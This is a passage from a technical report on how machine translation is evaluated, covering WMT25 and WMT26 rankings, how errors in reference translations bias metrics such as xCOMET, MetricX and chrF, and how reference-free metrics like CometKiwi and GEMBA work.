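### Early evidence from GPT models

The first detailed studies of GPT models gave reasons to expect a penalty. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2023) tested three of OpenAI's models in 18 translation directions and found them very competitive for languages with plenty of training data and weak for the others.

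Raunak, Menezes and colleagues (2023) then asked in *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* whether these models also translated in a different style. They measured how many source words had no counterpart in the output and how much the word order changed. When translating out of English, GPT models were less literal than conventional systems, especially with idioms. Freitag and colleagues had found that BLEU with ordinary references underrated this kind of translation. But the GPT translations scored about as well as the more literal ones, or better, on the study's quality metrics, so the study did not show that metrics penalised the difference in style.

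Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked whether human references were "gold or gilded". They used reference-free metrics to compare these references with translations by GPT-4 and their own model, ALMA, and the models' translations often scored higher. This is evidence of poor references only if the metrics are sound, because a metric that gave higher scores to machine-like phrasing would have produced the same result. The MQM ratings that Kim and colleagues collected don't depend on that assumption.

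### Which systems moved in 2025

By 2025, language models could hardly be compared with other systems, because all but one of the outside teams used generative language models. The useful distinction is between general-purpose models that the organisers only prompted, such as Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, and models that teams had adapted for translation.

WMT's automatic ranking, AutoRank, averages five metrics for most language pairs. Two, xCOMET and MetricX, use the reference. The other three are reference-free: CometKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. AutoRank's most visible mistake was ranking Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, first in every human-rated pair except English–Bhojpuri.

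The raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT level with the best for Korean and Italian, but fifth among the systems for Estonian and seventh for Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a likely reason is that its developers had used a larger version of xCOMET and an LLM judge as the reward in training. That points to a system tuned to the metrics rather than a reference that happened to suit it.

Claude 4 moved the other way. Among the systems that people rated, it ranked lower in AutoRank than in the human ratings for 12 of the 14 language pairs where AutoRank combined several metrics, and the same for the other two. The largest drop was for English–Chinese, from third in the human ratings to 12th in AutoRank. A shift this consistent is a bias against Claude 4, whatever its cause.

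English–Italian helps test whether references caused Claude 4's drop, because this pair had no human reference and every metric ran without one. Claude 4 still dropped by 3.5 places (counting a tie as half a place), compared with an average of 4.4 in the 13 pairs that had a reference. The drop therefore didn't depend on having a reference, although one pair can't rule out a small effect.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives the scores for each metric, so metrics with and without a reference can be compared on the same translations. The table shows where selected systems ranked among the 19 that people rated for English–Czech. An equals sign marks a tie.

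| System | Human raters | xCOMET (with reference) | MetricX (with reference) | CometKiwi (no reference) | GPT-4.1 as judge (no reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 9 | 6= | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium | 7 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude 4 | 8 | 17 | 17= | 17= | 9 |
| Command A | 11 | 15 | 16 | 15= | 11 |
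| Gemma 3 27B | 12= | 16 | 15 | 17= | 13 |
| GemTrans | 14 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Laniqo | 17 | 2 | 6= | 5 | 19 |

Seven of these, all except Shy-hunyuan-MT, GemTrans and Laniqo, are general-purpose models that the organisers prompted. Their average rank was 6.9 with the raters, 12.1 with xCOMET and 11.6 with MetricX. If they ranked lower with these metrics because the metrics reward closeness to the reference, they should have done better with CometKiwi, which uses no reference, but their average there was 13.5. With GPT-4.1 as the judge it was 6.9, the same as with the raters. For this language pair, the main difference is between trained metrics and prompted judges, not between metrics with and without a reference.

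The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the metrics differ in more than their inputs. A judge may also favour writing like its own. GPT-4.1 ranked its own translations second, while the raters ranked them sixth. Ranks are also relative, so the general-purpose models drop whenever other systems rise. Laniqo, which rose most, generates several candidate translations and uses metrics to choose among them.

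Cohere entered both Command A and a version adapted for the contest, which allows a closer look at that explanation. The team trained the adapted version on preferences between translations and used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate translation that agrees best with the others according to a metric. For Czech–German, the adaptation improved the AutoRank score from 4.8 to 2.1 (lower is better), but the raters' score fell from 86.8 to 85.6. For English–Czech, the adapted version did better on both measures, with the raters' score rising from 76.4 to 82.6. Better automatic scores after adaptation therefore did not always mean better translations.

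### When metrics are wrong for other reasons

Raters and metrics disagreed most on Egyptian Arabic. Raters gave GPT-4.1 77.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2, yet xCOMET ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and GPT-4.1 13th of 18. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. The human reference, which the raters scored highest of all, should have helped xCOMET detect this. A metric that followed the reference more closely would probably have done better, so xCOMET's error came from relying too little on the reference rather than from reference bias. CometKiwi, which uses no reference, made the same error and ranked GPT-4.1 16th.

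The evaluation of Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, is closer to a direct test. WMT considered its usual metrics unproven for the language, so it used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs. This metric uses only the output and the reference, so any advantage has to come from overlap with the reference.

Seven prompted general-purpose models ranked 7.3 out of 18 on average with the raters and 8.4 with chrF++, a drop of about one place. ONLINE-B, an anonymised commercial translation service, moved much further, rising from 14th with the raters to fourth with chrF++. Raters scored it 67.2, against 83.2 for Claude 4, but its chrF++ score was slightly higher, at 37.1 to 36.7. Reference bias would produce this pattern, with one system gaining from its wording at the expense of a better one. Confirming reference bias would require a second, independent reference,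 because chrF++ also makes mistakes that another reference wouldn't fix.

All these comparisons cover only the systems that AutoRank selected for human rating, usually about 18 per language pair. If AutoRank badly underrated a system, raters may never have seen its output, and the error wouldn't appear in the published results.

### What changed in 2026

For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every submitted system except obvious outliers. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting release covers 48 systems and contains 561,481 marked errors. The raters scored the paper's machine-generated references as if they came from a competing system.

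The references for the 2026 metrics contest also changed. They are either post-edited references or pseudo-references that a program selected and reviewed. Both kinds can favour the system they came from, so the results can't be compared directly with those from earlier years.

An automatic ranking of the 2026 entries suggests how much this could matter. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a reference-free LLM judge that gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. Human translations made from scratch averaged 13.3, behind many language models. The paper suggests that the judge may score polished texts higher than first drafts, or may penalise translations less for staying close to the source's structure, as post-edited ones tend to do.

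These are a judge's preferences, not human ratings, and they can't come from resemblance to a reference because the judge doesn't use one. But if post-edited text also serves as the reference, a reference-based metric could favour the same kind of output because it resembles the reference. Translations that people wrote from scratch would then be among those at a disadvantage.

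## How far do current metrics follow a reference that is wrong?

Metrics that use a reference depend on it heavily, even when they also receive the source. In two experiments from 2026, researchers kept a translation fixed and changed only the texts given to the metric with it. Typing errors throughout the reference lowered xCOMET scores by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unrelated reference lowered them by almost twice as much. In one experiment, a wrong name in the reference raised some scores, but this is probably a side effect of how the researchers made the test references.

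QE metrics are immune to all of this because they never receive a reference, although they can still be wrong for other reasons.

### Seven ways to damage a reference

Kim and colleagues, whose audit found errors in many of WMT's human references, built a test called REBEAL to measure how such errors affect scores. They took 705 English passages from WMT24++, an extension of WMT's 2024 test set to more languages, along with human translations into German, Chinese and Korean that post-editors had checked. These translations served as the clean references. If one of them read "Minister Schulz resigned on Monday after the vote", REBEAL's seven kinds of damage would look like this:

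| Damage | Reference afterwards |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | Minister Schulz ersigned on Monday after the vtoe |
| Source text copied in | Minister Schulz trat am Montag after the vote |
| Wrong language | El ministro Schulz dimitió el lunes tras la votación |
| Neighbouring sentence instead | His deputy will take over next week |
| Neighbouring sentence added | Minister Schulz resigned on Monday after the vote. His deputy will take over next week |
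| Reversed negation | Minister Schulz did not resign on Monday after the vote |
| Swapped name | Minister Braun resigned on Monday after the vote |

Simple programs made most of the changes, while GPT-5.5 reversed the negations and chose the new names. The typing errors and copied source text affected 30%, 60% or 90% of the reference. As a check, native speakers compared 300 clean references per language with their damaged versions. They preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

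In the median WMT test set, the seven types match only 38% of the errors that annotators marked in the reference. They leave out awkward style and most mistranslations.

Kim and colleagues scored the same output with the clean reference and with the damaged one. The violation rate is the share of passages that score higher with the damaged reference, and the robustness gap is the average fall in score. If M(h, r) is the score of output h with the clean reference r, and r̃ is the damaged reference, then

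violation rate = share of passages where M(h, r̃) > M(h, r)

robustness gap = average of M(h, r) − M(h, r̃)

Suppose three outputs score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 with clean references, and 0.60, 0.82 and 0.70 with damaged ones. One of the three scores rises, so the violation rate is 33%. The gap is (0.30 − 0.02 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.14.

Kim and colleagues call a metric robust if its violation rate is near zero and its gap is positive, meaning that scores fall when the reference gets worse. But the output hasn't changed, so any fall penalizes it for errors in the reference. A metric that judged the output only against the source would have a gap of zero. A metric that only counted shared words would have a low violation rate, because most damage to the reference removes matching words. The gap is therefore a more useful measure of reference bias than the violation rate, and a gap close to zero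 is better than a large one.

### What the damage cost

The test covered five metrics that use a reference, including UniTE, which this report has not yet discussed. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) explains that this learned metric can use the source, the reference or both, and that it processes its input texts together, unlike COMET.

The table gives the average fall in score across the three language pairs, with the violation rate in brackets. chrF runs from 0 to 100, xCOMET from 0 to 1, and MetricX gives penalties from 0 to 25, so the falls are comparable only within a column.

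| Damage | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 19.7 (0%) | 0.094 (0%) | 0.74 (1%) | 0.33 (2%) | 8.1 (1%) |
| Source text copied in | 25.5 (1%) | 0.100 (0%) | 0.96 (0%) | 0.37 (1%) | 9.6 (1%) |
| Wrong language | 40.0 (0%) | 0.060 (0%) | 0.49 (4%) | 0.18 (12%) | 0.8 (14%) |
| Neighbouring sentence instead | 26.9 (0%) | 0.066 (4%) | 0.93 (6%) | 0.46 (4%) | 7.1 (4%) |
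| Neighbouring sentence added | 13.0 (0%) | 0.023 (0%) | 0.57 (3%) | 0.12 (3%) | 7.2 (0%) |
| Reversed negation | 5.3 (6%) | 0.011 (5%) | 0.40 (2%) | 0.07 (7%) | 1.2 (4%) |
| Swapped name | −43.3 (98%) | −0.037 (95%) | −0.08 (65%) | 0.06 (27%) | 1.2 (23%) |

Typing errors don't change what the reference means, though at higher strengths they make it hard to read. Even the mildest typing errors added 6.2 points to the MetricX penalty, more than the 5 points an MQM annotator would deduct for a major error in the output. Reversing a negation makes the reference false, but it added only 1.2 points. xCOMET scores followed the same pattern, falling by 0.21 for the mildest typing errors and 0.07 for the reversed negation. The loss depended more on how much of the reference's text changed than on how much its meaning changed.

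Reversed negations caused only a small loss for xCOMET and MetricX, but also for chrF, which doesn't use the source. The small loss therefore doesn't show that xCOMET and MetricX used the source to correct for the faulty reference. One changed word may have little effect on any of these scores.

Kim and colleagues count it as a failure that xCOMET and MetricX lost so little when the reference was in the wrong language. This is debatable, because a Chinese translation of the English source has the right meaning, and a multilingual metric could reasonably use it to confirm that a German output is correct. For xCOMET, however, this worked only on short passages. In English–German, its average score with wrong-language references was 0.83 for the shortest passages and 0.24 for the longest.

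### The puzzle of the swapped names

According to the table, a wrong name in the reference raises chrF by 43 points and does so in 98% of passages. This can't happen if only the name has changed. Suppose the output is "Minister Schulz stepped down on Monday". It shares four of its six words with the clean reference ("Minister", "Schulz", "on" and "Monday") and three with the version that names Braun. Swapping a name removes matches and can add new ones only by coincidence, and the same is true of the runs of characters that chrF counts. Because chrF also depends on how much of the reference appears in the output, a shorter name could raise it slightly, but not by 43 points.

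The procedure in the paper's appendices doesn't explain the rise either. A program called spaCy finds the names in a text, GPT-5.5 suggests another name of the same kind for each, and the rest should stay the same. But in one example in the appendices, other wording changed. The English source is about how long a device runs on a full charge and contains no names. The clean German reference begins *Wenn sie aufgeladen ist* ("When it is charged"). The name-swapped reference is *Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden*, which is worded differently and starts with a surname. It looks like an altered version of *Voll aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden* ("Fully charged, it lasts about 4 hours"). *Voll* means "fully" here but is also a surname, so spaCy could have mistaken it for a name.

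This suggests that the name-swapped references came from a different set of translations. One possible source is WMT24++ itself, which stores both the first human translation of each passage and the version that post-editors approved. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that post-editors changed 42.8% of segments on average. Confusing the two versions could explain the different wording, but not the rise in chrF, because there is no reason to expect a system's output to match the first version so much more closely than the approved one.

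The outputs themselves are a more likely source. chrF can't go below zero, and wrong-language references lowered it by 52.6 points for German, so the outputs must have averaged at least 52.6 with the clean references. Adding the 32.8 points that German outputs gained from swapped names gives about 85 out of 100. The same calculation gives 83 for Korean and about 82 for Chinese. These figures are approximate because the name test covers only passages in which spaCy found a name (425 in German, 366 in Korean and 347 in Chinese). They are still very high compared with another of Kim and colleagues' tests, in which two professional German translations of the same passages averaged only 52 to 60 against each other.

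Swapping names in the outputs would produce references this similar. It would also explain why chrF rose most, by 49 points, in the passages with the fewest names and least, by 33, in those with the most, since replacing fewer names leaves more of the output unchanged. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and only their data could confirm it, but it fits the results much better than their explanation that metrics reward wrong names.

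If it is right, chrF rose because the new reference was almost a copy of the output. xCOMET and MetricX scores fell slightly on average even though the reference's wording was now much closer to the output's, so these metrics may well have reacted to the wrong names. The paper's claim that no metric detects a swapped name would then be unfounded, as would its warning that a single wrong name is the hardest to detect. That warning relies on xCOMET's violation rate, which was 9% in passages with many names and 38% in those with few.

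The learned metrics' overall advantage in robustness also depends on whether the paper's name test is sound. Averaged over all seven kinds of damage, MetricX and xCOMET have the lowest violation rates (7% and 8%), and chrF and BERTScore the highest (15% each). Without the swapped names, the order reverses, with chrF and BERTScore averaging between 1% and 2%, UniTE 3%, MetricX 4% and xCOMET 5%.

Kim and colleagues also asked the language model Qwen3.5-27B to translate the English passages with either a clean or a damaged reference in its prompt. They then counted the edits per 100 words needed to turn its output into the clean reference. Six kinds of damage added 23 to 25 edits, but swapped names added only 1.4. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignores wrong names, and that metrics could learn to do the same. Yet reversing a negation also changes only a word or two, and it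 added about as many edits as supplying a reference in another language. The name-swapped references may therefore differ from the rest in some way besides what was edited.

### Do the rankings change?

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems using clean and damaged references, and counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. The table shows the range across the three language pairs for the two kinds of damage with the largest effects.

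| Metric | Pairs reversed by swapped names | Pairs reversed by wrong-language references |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 6–8 | 0–1 |
| BERTScore | 5–7 | 0–1 |
| UniTE | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| xCOMET | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| MetricX | 1–3 | 3–4 |

The other five kinds of damage reversed two pairs at most. Typing errors, for instance, added 8.1 points to the average MetricX penalty but barely changed the ranking. Wrong-language references added only 0.8 points but reversed three or four pairs. The size of the fall in scores is therefore a poor predictor of how much the ranking will change.

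The name-swapped references may have reversed so many chrF rankings because they came from one system's output. They would then favour that system and others with similar wording, much as a post-edited reference favours the system whose output the editor corrected. This would be reference bias, but the swapped names would not be its cause.

The chrF result for wrong-language references is also surprising. No pair changed order for German or Chinese, although a German output and a Chinese or Korean reference share little apart from numbers, punctuation and occasional names in Latin script. If every reference had been in the wrong language, chrF should have had almost nothing to rank the systems by, but the paper doesn't say whether the damaged references replaced all the clean ones or only some. It also doesn't report how many pairs would change order if a second sound reference replaced the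 first, so it is hard to tell how unusual three or four reversals are.

### Errors that nobody planted

REBEAL's errors are artificial, so Kim and colleagues also looked for the same effect with real ones. They used the English–German part of WMT's 2024 contest, which has two human references, refA and refB. They treated refB as the output and scored it against refA on the 288 passages where annotators had found no errors in refB. RefA was also error-free in 73 of these passages and had at least one error in the other 215.

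| Metric | Average score, refA clean | Average score, refA flawed | Correlation with MQM, refA clean | Correlation with MQM, refA flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 59.9 | 52.2 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| xCOMET | 0.961 | 0.910 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| CometKiwi (no reference) | 0.963 | 0.895 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

xCOMET's scores were lower, and agreed less with human ratings, on passages where refA has errors. CometKiwi, a QE metric that never received refA, lost the same amount of correlation on these passages, and its average score fell by even more than xCOMET's. The passages must therefore differ in other ways, perhaps by being harder to translate or score. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, xCOMET's loss of correlation comes from the passages rather than the reference. MetricX's correlation with human ratings hardly changed, from 0.26 to 0.24.

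The paper does treat chrF's change from a positive to a negative correlation as support for its main results. This change is difficult to interpret because annotators found no errors in refB. Its MQM penalty is therefore zero in all 288 passages, and scores can't correlate with a constant. In the 73 clean passages, refA's penalty is zero too. The paper doesn't explain which ratings it used instead. Even if those ratings are suitable, a correlation of 0.14 over 73 passages is too weak to distinguish from zero.

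The group sizes are also odd. RefA has errors in 75% of these passages, compared with 47.6% in the full test set. If anything, one would expect fewer errors than usual in passages that another translator got right.

### Having the source and relying on it

xCOMET and MetricX lost much of their score in REBEAL even though the source, which they also received, was undamaged. Gain and colleagues distinguish between a metric having access to the source and being grounded in it. A hybrid metric has access if the source is one of its inputs. It is grounded only if the source decides the score when the source and the reference conflict.

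Gain and colleagues tested this with examples from ACES, a collection of 36,476 examples that Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) describe in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. Gain and colleagues used the good translations from 6,902 of these examples, covering eight translation directions into English and six out of it.

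They scored each good translation three times, first with its own source and reference, then with the source replaced by one from another example in the same language pair, and finally with the source restored and the reference replaced instead. Suppose the translation is about a minister's resignation and the other example is about a football match. The translation is completely wrong for the football source, so its score should fall sharply. When only the reference is about football, the translation is still correct for its source, so a grounded metric should lower its score much less.

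For a good translation g with source s and reference r, and a source s′ and reference r′ from another example, they compared the average losses:

ratio = average of [M(s, g, r) − M(s, g, r′)] / average of [M(s, g, r) − M(s′, g, r)]

A ratio above 1 means that replacing the reference worsened the score more than replacing the source did. MetricX gives penalties, so its losses are increases in the penalty.

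| Metric | Original score | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Ratio | Examples where replacing the reference did more damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 | 99.5% |
| xCOMET | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.50 | 96.2% |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.34 | 74.9% |

COMET takes the source as input, but its score depends very little on it. A translation kept 95% of its COMET score when the source was replaced with an unrelated one. The ratio was at least 8 in all 14 directions. xCOMET's score changed a lot with both replacements, and its ratio stayed between 1.42 and 1.87. Gain and colleagues suggest that xCOMET uses the source more because its training includes finding errors, although their experiment doesn't test this.

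For MetricX, the result depends on the direction of translation. Replacing the reference did 1.68 times as much damage as replacing the source for translations into English, but 0.99 times as much for translations out of English. The second figure averages results that range from 0.80 for English–German to 1.70 for English–Russian. MetricX may rely more on whichever text is in English, but the experiment can't confirm this because either the source or the reference was in English in every translation direction tested. Pairs such as German–Japanese would be needed to separate the effect of a text's language from the effect of its role as source or reference.

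In an earlier study of COMET, Rei and colleagues (2023) estimated how much each word of an output contributed to the score, and checked whether this picked out the words that MQM annotators had marked as errors. They measured how often an error word ranked above a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing COMET's embeddings of the output's words with those of the source gave 0.614. Comparing them with those of the reference gave 0.679, and using both gave slightly less (0.669). They concluded that such metrics may sometimes largely ignore the source. The replacement test suggests a milder conclusion, because a wrong source lowered COMET's score in 98% of examples, though only slightly.

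Other metrics besides COMET have this problem. Moghe and colleagues tested whether 47 metrics from WMT's 2022 and 2023 contests scored good translations above incorrect ones, and found that most tended to disregard information in the source. Gain and colleagues also discuss a 2024 experiment by Xu Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked 89.1% of system pairs correctly when it graded translations using only the reference, but 87.6% when the prompt also included the source. That model is several generations old, so newer LLM judges may handle the source better.

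These results help explain why a metric can agree well with human raters and still make little use of the source. The output is easier to compare with the reference than with the source because the output and reference are in the same language. If most references are good, similarity to them predicts human ratings well, and learning the harder comparison with the source would do little to improve a metric trained on those ratings. Gain and colleagues accept that relying on the reference can improve agreement with raters, but object that it fails when the reference is wrong or when the source allows a reading that the reference doesn't.

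### What an unrelated reference can show

When the replacement test swapped in a source on a different subject, COMET lowered its scores by only 0.04, even though this is about the easiest mismatch to detect. It is therefore unlikely to catch a subtle mistranslation that the output and the reference share. If both have "May" where the source has "March", the output will probably score almost as well as if it were correct.

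The result for replaced references doesn't extend directly to ordinary references. Suppose two metrics both take 0.4 off a translation's score when its reference is replaced with one about football. If the reference is instead a correct translation with different wording, one metric might take off 0.01 and the other 0.10. The replacement test would give both metrics the same result, even though the second is far more likely to penalise a good paraphrase. The test also doesn't compare systems, so it can't show whether such a penalty would change their ranking.

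Mismatched references are also unlike the data on which developers normally train these metrics, where the source, output and reference all belong together. That training doesn't teach a metric which of the three to disregard when they conflict, so its scores on mismatched references may be a poor guide to its scores when a reference has one bad phrase. REBEAL's milder damage is closer to normal use, but even its lightest typing errors affect 30% of the reference.

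The choice of examples may also have inflated the ratios. Moghe and colleagues explain that an ACES example can be built by using a copy of the reference as the good translation and inserting an error into a second copy. The good translation is then identical to the original reference, so replacing that reference reduces similarity more than it would for a typical output. Gain and colleagues don't report how many of their examples were built this way.

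The right value for the ratio is also debatable. Gain and colleagues want it to be well below 1, because the source defines what a correct translation is. A developer who cares mainly about agreement with human ratings might accept a ratio above 1 if the references were reliable, since comparing two texts in the same language is easier. A low ratio also wouldn't prove that a metric captures the source's meaning. Gain and colleagues warn against simply maximising sensitivity to the source, because a score can change with the source without reflecting its meaning.

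To learn how metrics treat ordinary references, researchers would need to vary the references' wording while keeping their meaning correct, as Freitag and colleagues did in 2020 with paraphrases for BLEU and BERTScore. WMT24++ already has some of the material for this. Where post-editors changed an acceptable first translation, researchers could score the same outputs against both versions, and any change in the ranking would come from the reference.

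## How can a translation be scored without a reference?

A metric without a reference has to compare the source with the output, which is in a different language. Researchers have built such metrics in three ways: by calculating how probable the output is under a translation model, by training a neural network to predict human ratings, and by prompting a large language model to grade the output or mark its errors. In all three, human translations or ratings shape the metric before it scores anything.

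Suppose the German source of the minister sentence is *Der Minister trat am Montag nach der Abstimmung zurück*. Against an ordinary reference, BLEU gave almost the same score to "On Monday, after the vote, the minister stepped down" and "The minister resigned on Sunday after the vote". The source alone is enough to show that the second translation is wrong, because *Montag* means Monday.

### Probability under a translation model

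A neural translation model writes its output one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens so far. It can do the same for a translation that another system wrote, which is how Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, built a metric called Prism. Its reference-free version, Prism-src, is the average log-probability of the output's tokens:

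H(y | x) = (1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source, y is the output, and the sum runs over the output's T tokens. The highest possible score is 0, which requires the model to give every token a probability of 1. Dividing by T stops long outputs from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. A system's score is the average over all passages.

Thompson and Post give the token values for one example. It uses the reference-based version, which replaces the source with an English reference, but the arithmetic is the same. The reference is "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." An exact copy averages −0.13. If the output has "Berlin" instead of "Madrid", that one token gets −10.34, a probability of about 1 in 31,000, and the average falls to −1.06. The correct paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" averages −0.57, so it loses about half as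 much as the output with the wrong city. When the source is the input, a correct translation also scores lower if the model gives its wording a lower probability.

Prism's model has about 745 million parameters. Thompson and Post trained it without human quality ratings, on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages, mainly from Wikipedia, news sites, the European Parliament and the United Nations. They also tried adding the probability of the source given the output to Prism-src, but it didn't help.

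Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, call this method peer evaluation, because one translation system evaluates others. They discuss an objection they call circularity, that a model able to tell which translation is best could do the translating itself. They answer that the scoring model may be too large or slow to deploy. They also found that a model can rank other systems well even when its own translations are worse than theirs. Their model's translations were average or below by BLEU in most language pairs, but its scores agreed with human raters about as well as BLEU did.

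Thompson and Post's results suggest that the scoring model's translation ability still matters. Giving Prism the reference instead of the source improved its agreement with raters in every language pair except German–Czech, the only pair in which Prism's model translated better than the best contest system. Thompson and Post infer that a reference helps the model judge systems that translate better than it does. But German–Czech is only one exception, and its systems were unusual because they learned without any paired translations.

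An average can also hide a serious error in a long passage, so Agrawal and colleagues tried other ways to combine the token values, including the median and the minimum. In the Madrid example, the median is −0.11 for the exact copy and −0.12 for the version with Berlin, so it barely reflects the error. The minimum falls from −0.26 to −10.34, but it depends only on the worst token.

### Networks trained on human ratings

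A developer can also train a network directly on human ratings instead of relying on a translation model's probabilities. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) does this with a multilingual language model. COMET processes its texts separately, but CometKiwi first joins the output and the source into one sequence, so the numbers that represent "Sunday" can depend on *Montag* from the first layer onwards. The program takes a learned weighted average of the model's layers and keeps the vector for a special marker at the start of the sequence. A small two-layer network turns that vector into a score.

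Training had two stages. The first used 657,000 WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, collected by direct assessment (DA), in which a rater gives each translation a number from 0 to 100 without marking errors. The inputs in this stage included references, which the finished metric doesn't use, because Rei and colleagues found that including them improved performance in several language pairs. The second stage used only sources and outputs, with further DA ratings and with MQM ratings from 2020 and 2021.

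Some versions also learned to label each word of the output as OK or BAD. Their training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = λ₁ · ½(rating − prediction)² + λ₂ · (error in the word labels)

CometKiwi is the name of several models. The 2022 contest entry combined the scores of six networks for DA and 11 for MQM, while the public release is a single, less accurate network. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) built more versions in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* uses one of these, CometKiwi-XL.

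Google's MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained one network on three kinds of example: the translation with its source, the translation with a reference, and the translation with both. An evaluator can use the network for quality estimation by leaving out the reference. Juraska and colleagues hoped that the mixture would also make the network rely less on a poor reference, but Kim and colleagues' tests with damaged references suggest that it did so only partly.

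Juraska and colleagues built MetricX-24 by training mT5, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters, in two stages. They first used DA ratings, adjusted for each rater's average and spread to make strict and lenient raters comparable. They then used one DA rating for every four MQM ratings, because MQM ratings exist for only a few language pairs and training on them alone had made the metric worse in others. The metric predicts a penalty from 0 to 25.

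Real contest data contains few absurd translations, so Juraska and colleagues constructed some and assigned penalties to them:

| Constructed output | Assigned penalty |
|---|---|
| Empty text | 25 |
| Random words in the target language | 25 |
| A human translation of some other sentence | 25 |
| A translation with a sentence missing, or with 20–80% of its words cut from the end | 5–25 |
| The reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 |
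| The reference itself | 0 |

These additions were necessary because, after second-stage training on MQM ratings alone, the network scored a real translation above an empty one only 51% of the time, even when it had a reference. Adding the DA ratings and the constructed examples raised this to 97%.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the metric's mT5 model with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The input now includes the names of both languages and, for a language like Arabic, the country. This is meant to help the metric score copied source text correctly when copying is acceptable, as it can be between two dialects. The last line of the input specifies whether the score should be MQM or ESA. Only one year of ESA ratings existed, so the researchers substituted DA ratings during training, since both use a scale from 0 to 100.

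Juraska and colleagues also limited examples without a source to the first stage. MQM raters work from the source and have no reference, so their ratings may depend on details missing from examples without a source.

### Prompting a language model

GEMBA requires no training on ratings. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT-4 the names of the two languages, the source and the output, and asked for a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). The reference-based version adds the reference to the same prompt. If the reply contains no valid score, the program reruns the prompt with more randomness until it gets one. It then averages the scores for each system. Kocmi and Federmann also tried star ratings and verbal quality classes.

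Without a reference, GPT-4 gave 60.6% of the passages a score of 95, 14.1% a score of 100 and 13.0% a score of 90. Two translations of the same passage therefore often tie, even if one is better. Systems can still differ in their average scores. For example, a system that gets 95 on 80 passages and 80 on the other 20 averages 92, while a system that gets 95 on 70 passages and 80 on the other 30 averages 90.5.

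A single number also doesn't show what is wrong with a translation. In *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), Kocmi and Federmann asked GPT-4 to list each error with its category and severity. The prompt uses the same three worked examples for every language pair, so an evaluator can use it for a new pair without collecting examples first.

The list of categories affects which errors the model reports. An early version included "locale convention", which covers things like date and currency formats, and GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of the errors it reported in this category. In one case it flagged the word "Euros" in a correct translation from Czech, perhaps because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these errors reappeared under other labels and the rest disappeared. *TQLite* (2026) reports that rewording the GEMBA-MQM prompt to remove ambiguities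 also changed its results, making them slightly worse.

A model can also list different errors when given the same prompt again. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) therefore uses GPT-4.1-mini to annotate every passage ten times. It converts each list of errors into a score, discards scores more than two standard deviations from the mean and takes a weighted average of the rest.

### Turning error marks into a score

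"The minister resigned on Sunday after the vote" contains one major error, so its MQM penalty is 5. WMT (2026) uses a different conversion for its latest error-marking contest:

score = 100 − 10 × (major errors) − 2.5 × (minor errors)

The score can't fall below 0, and a single major error that covers the whole passage also gives 0. The output with "Sunday" scores 90. "On Monday, after the vote, the minister stepped down" has no errors, so it gets a penalty of 0 under MQM and a score of 100 under WMT's conversion. Both conversions separate the two outputs clearly, as long as the evaluator catches the wrong day and accepts "stepped down".

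The conversions don't always agree about which translation is better. A major error counts as much as five minor ones under MQM, but only four under WMT's conversion:

| Errors in the passage | MQM penalty (lower is better) | WMT 2026 score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| One major | 5 | 90 |
| Two major | 10 | 80 |
| Nine minor | 9 | 77.5 |

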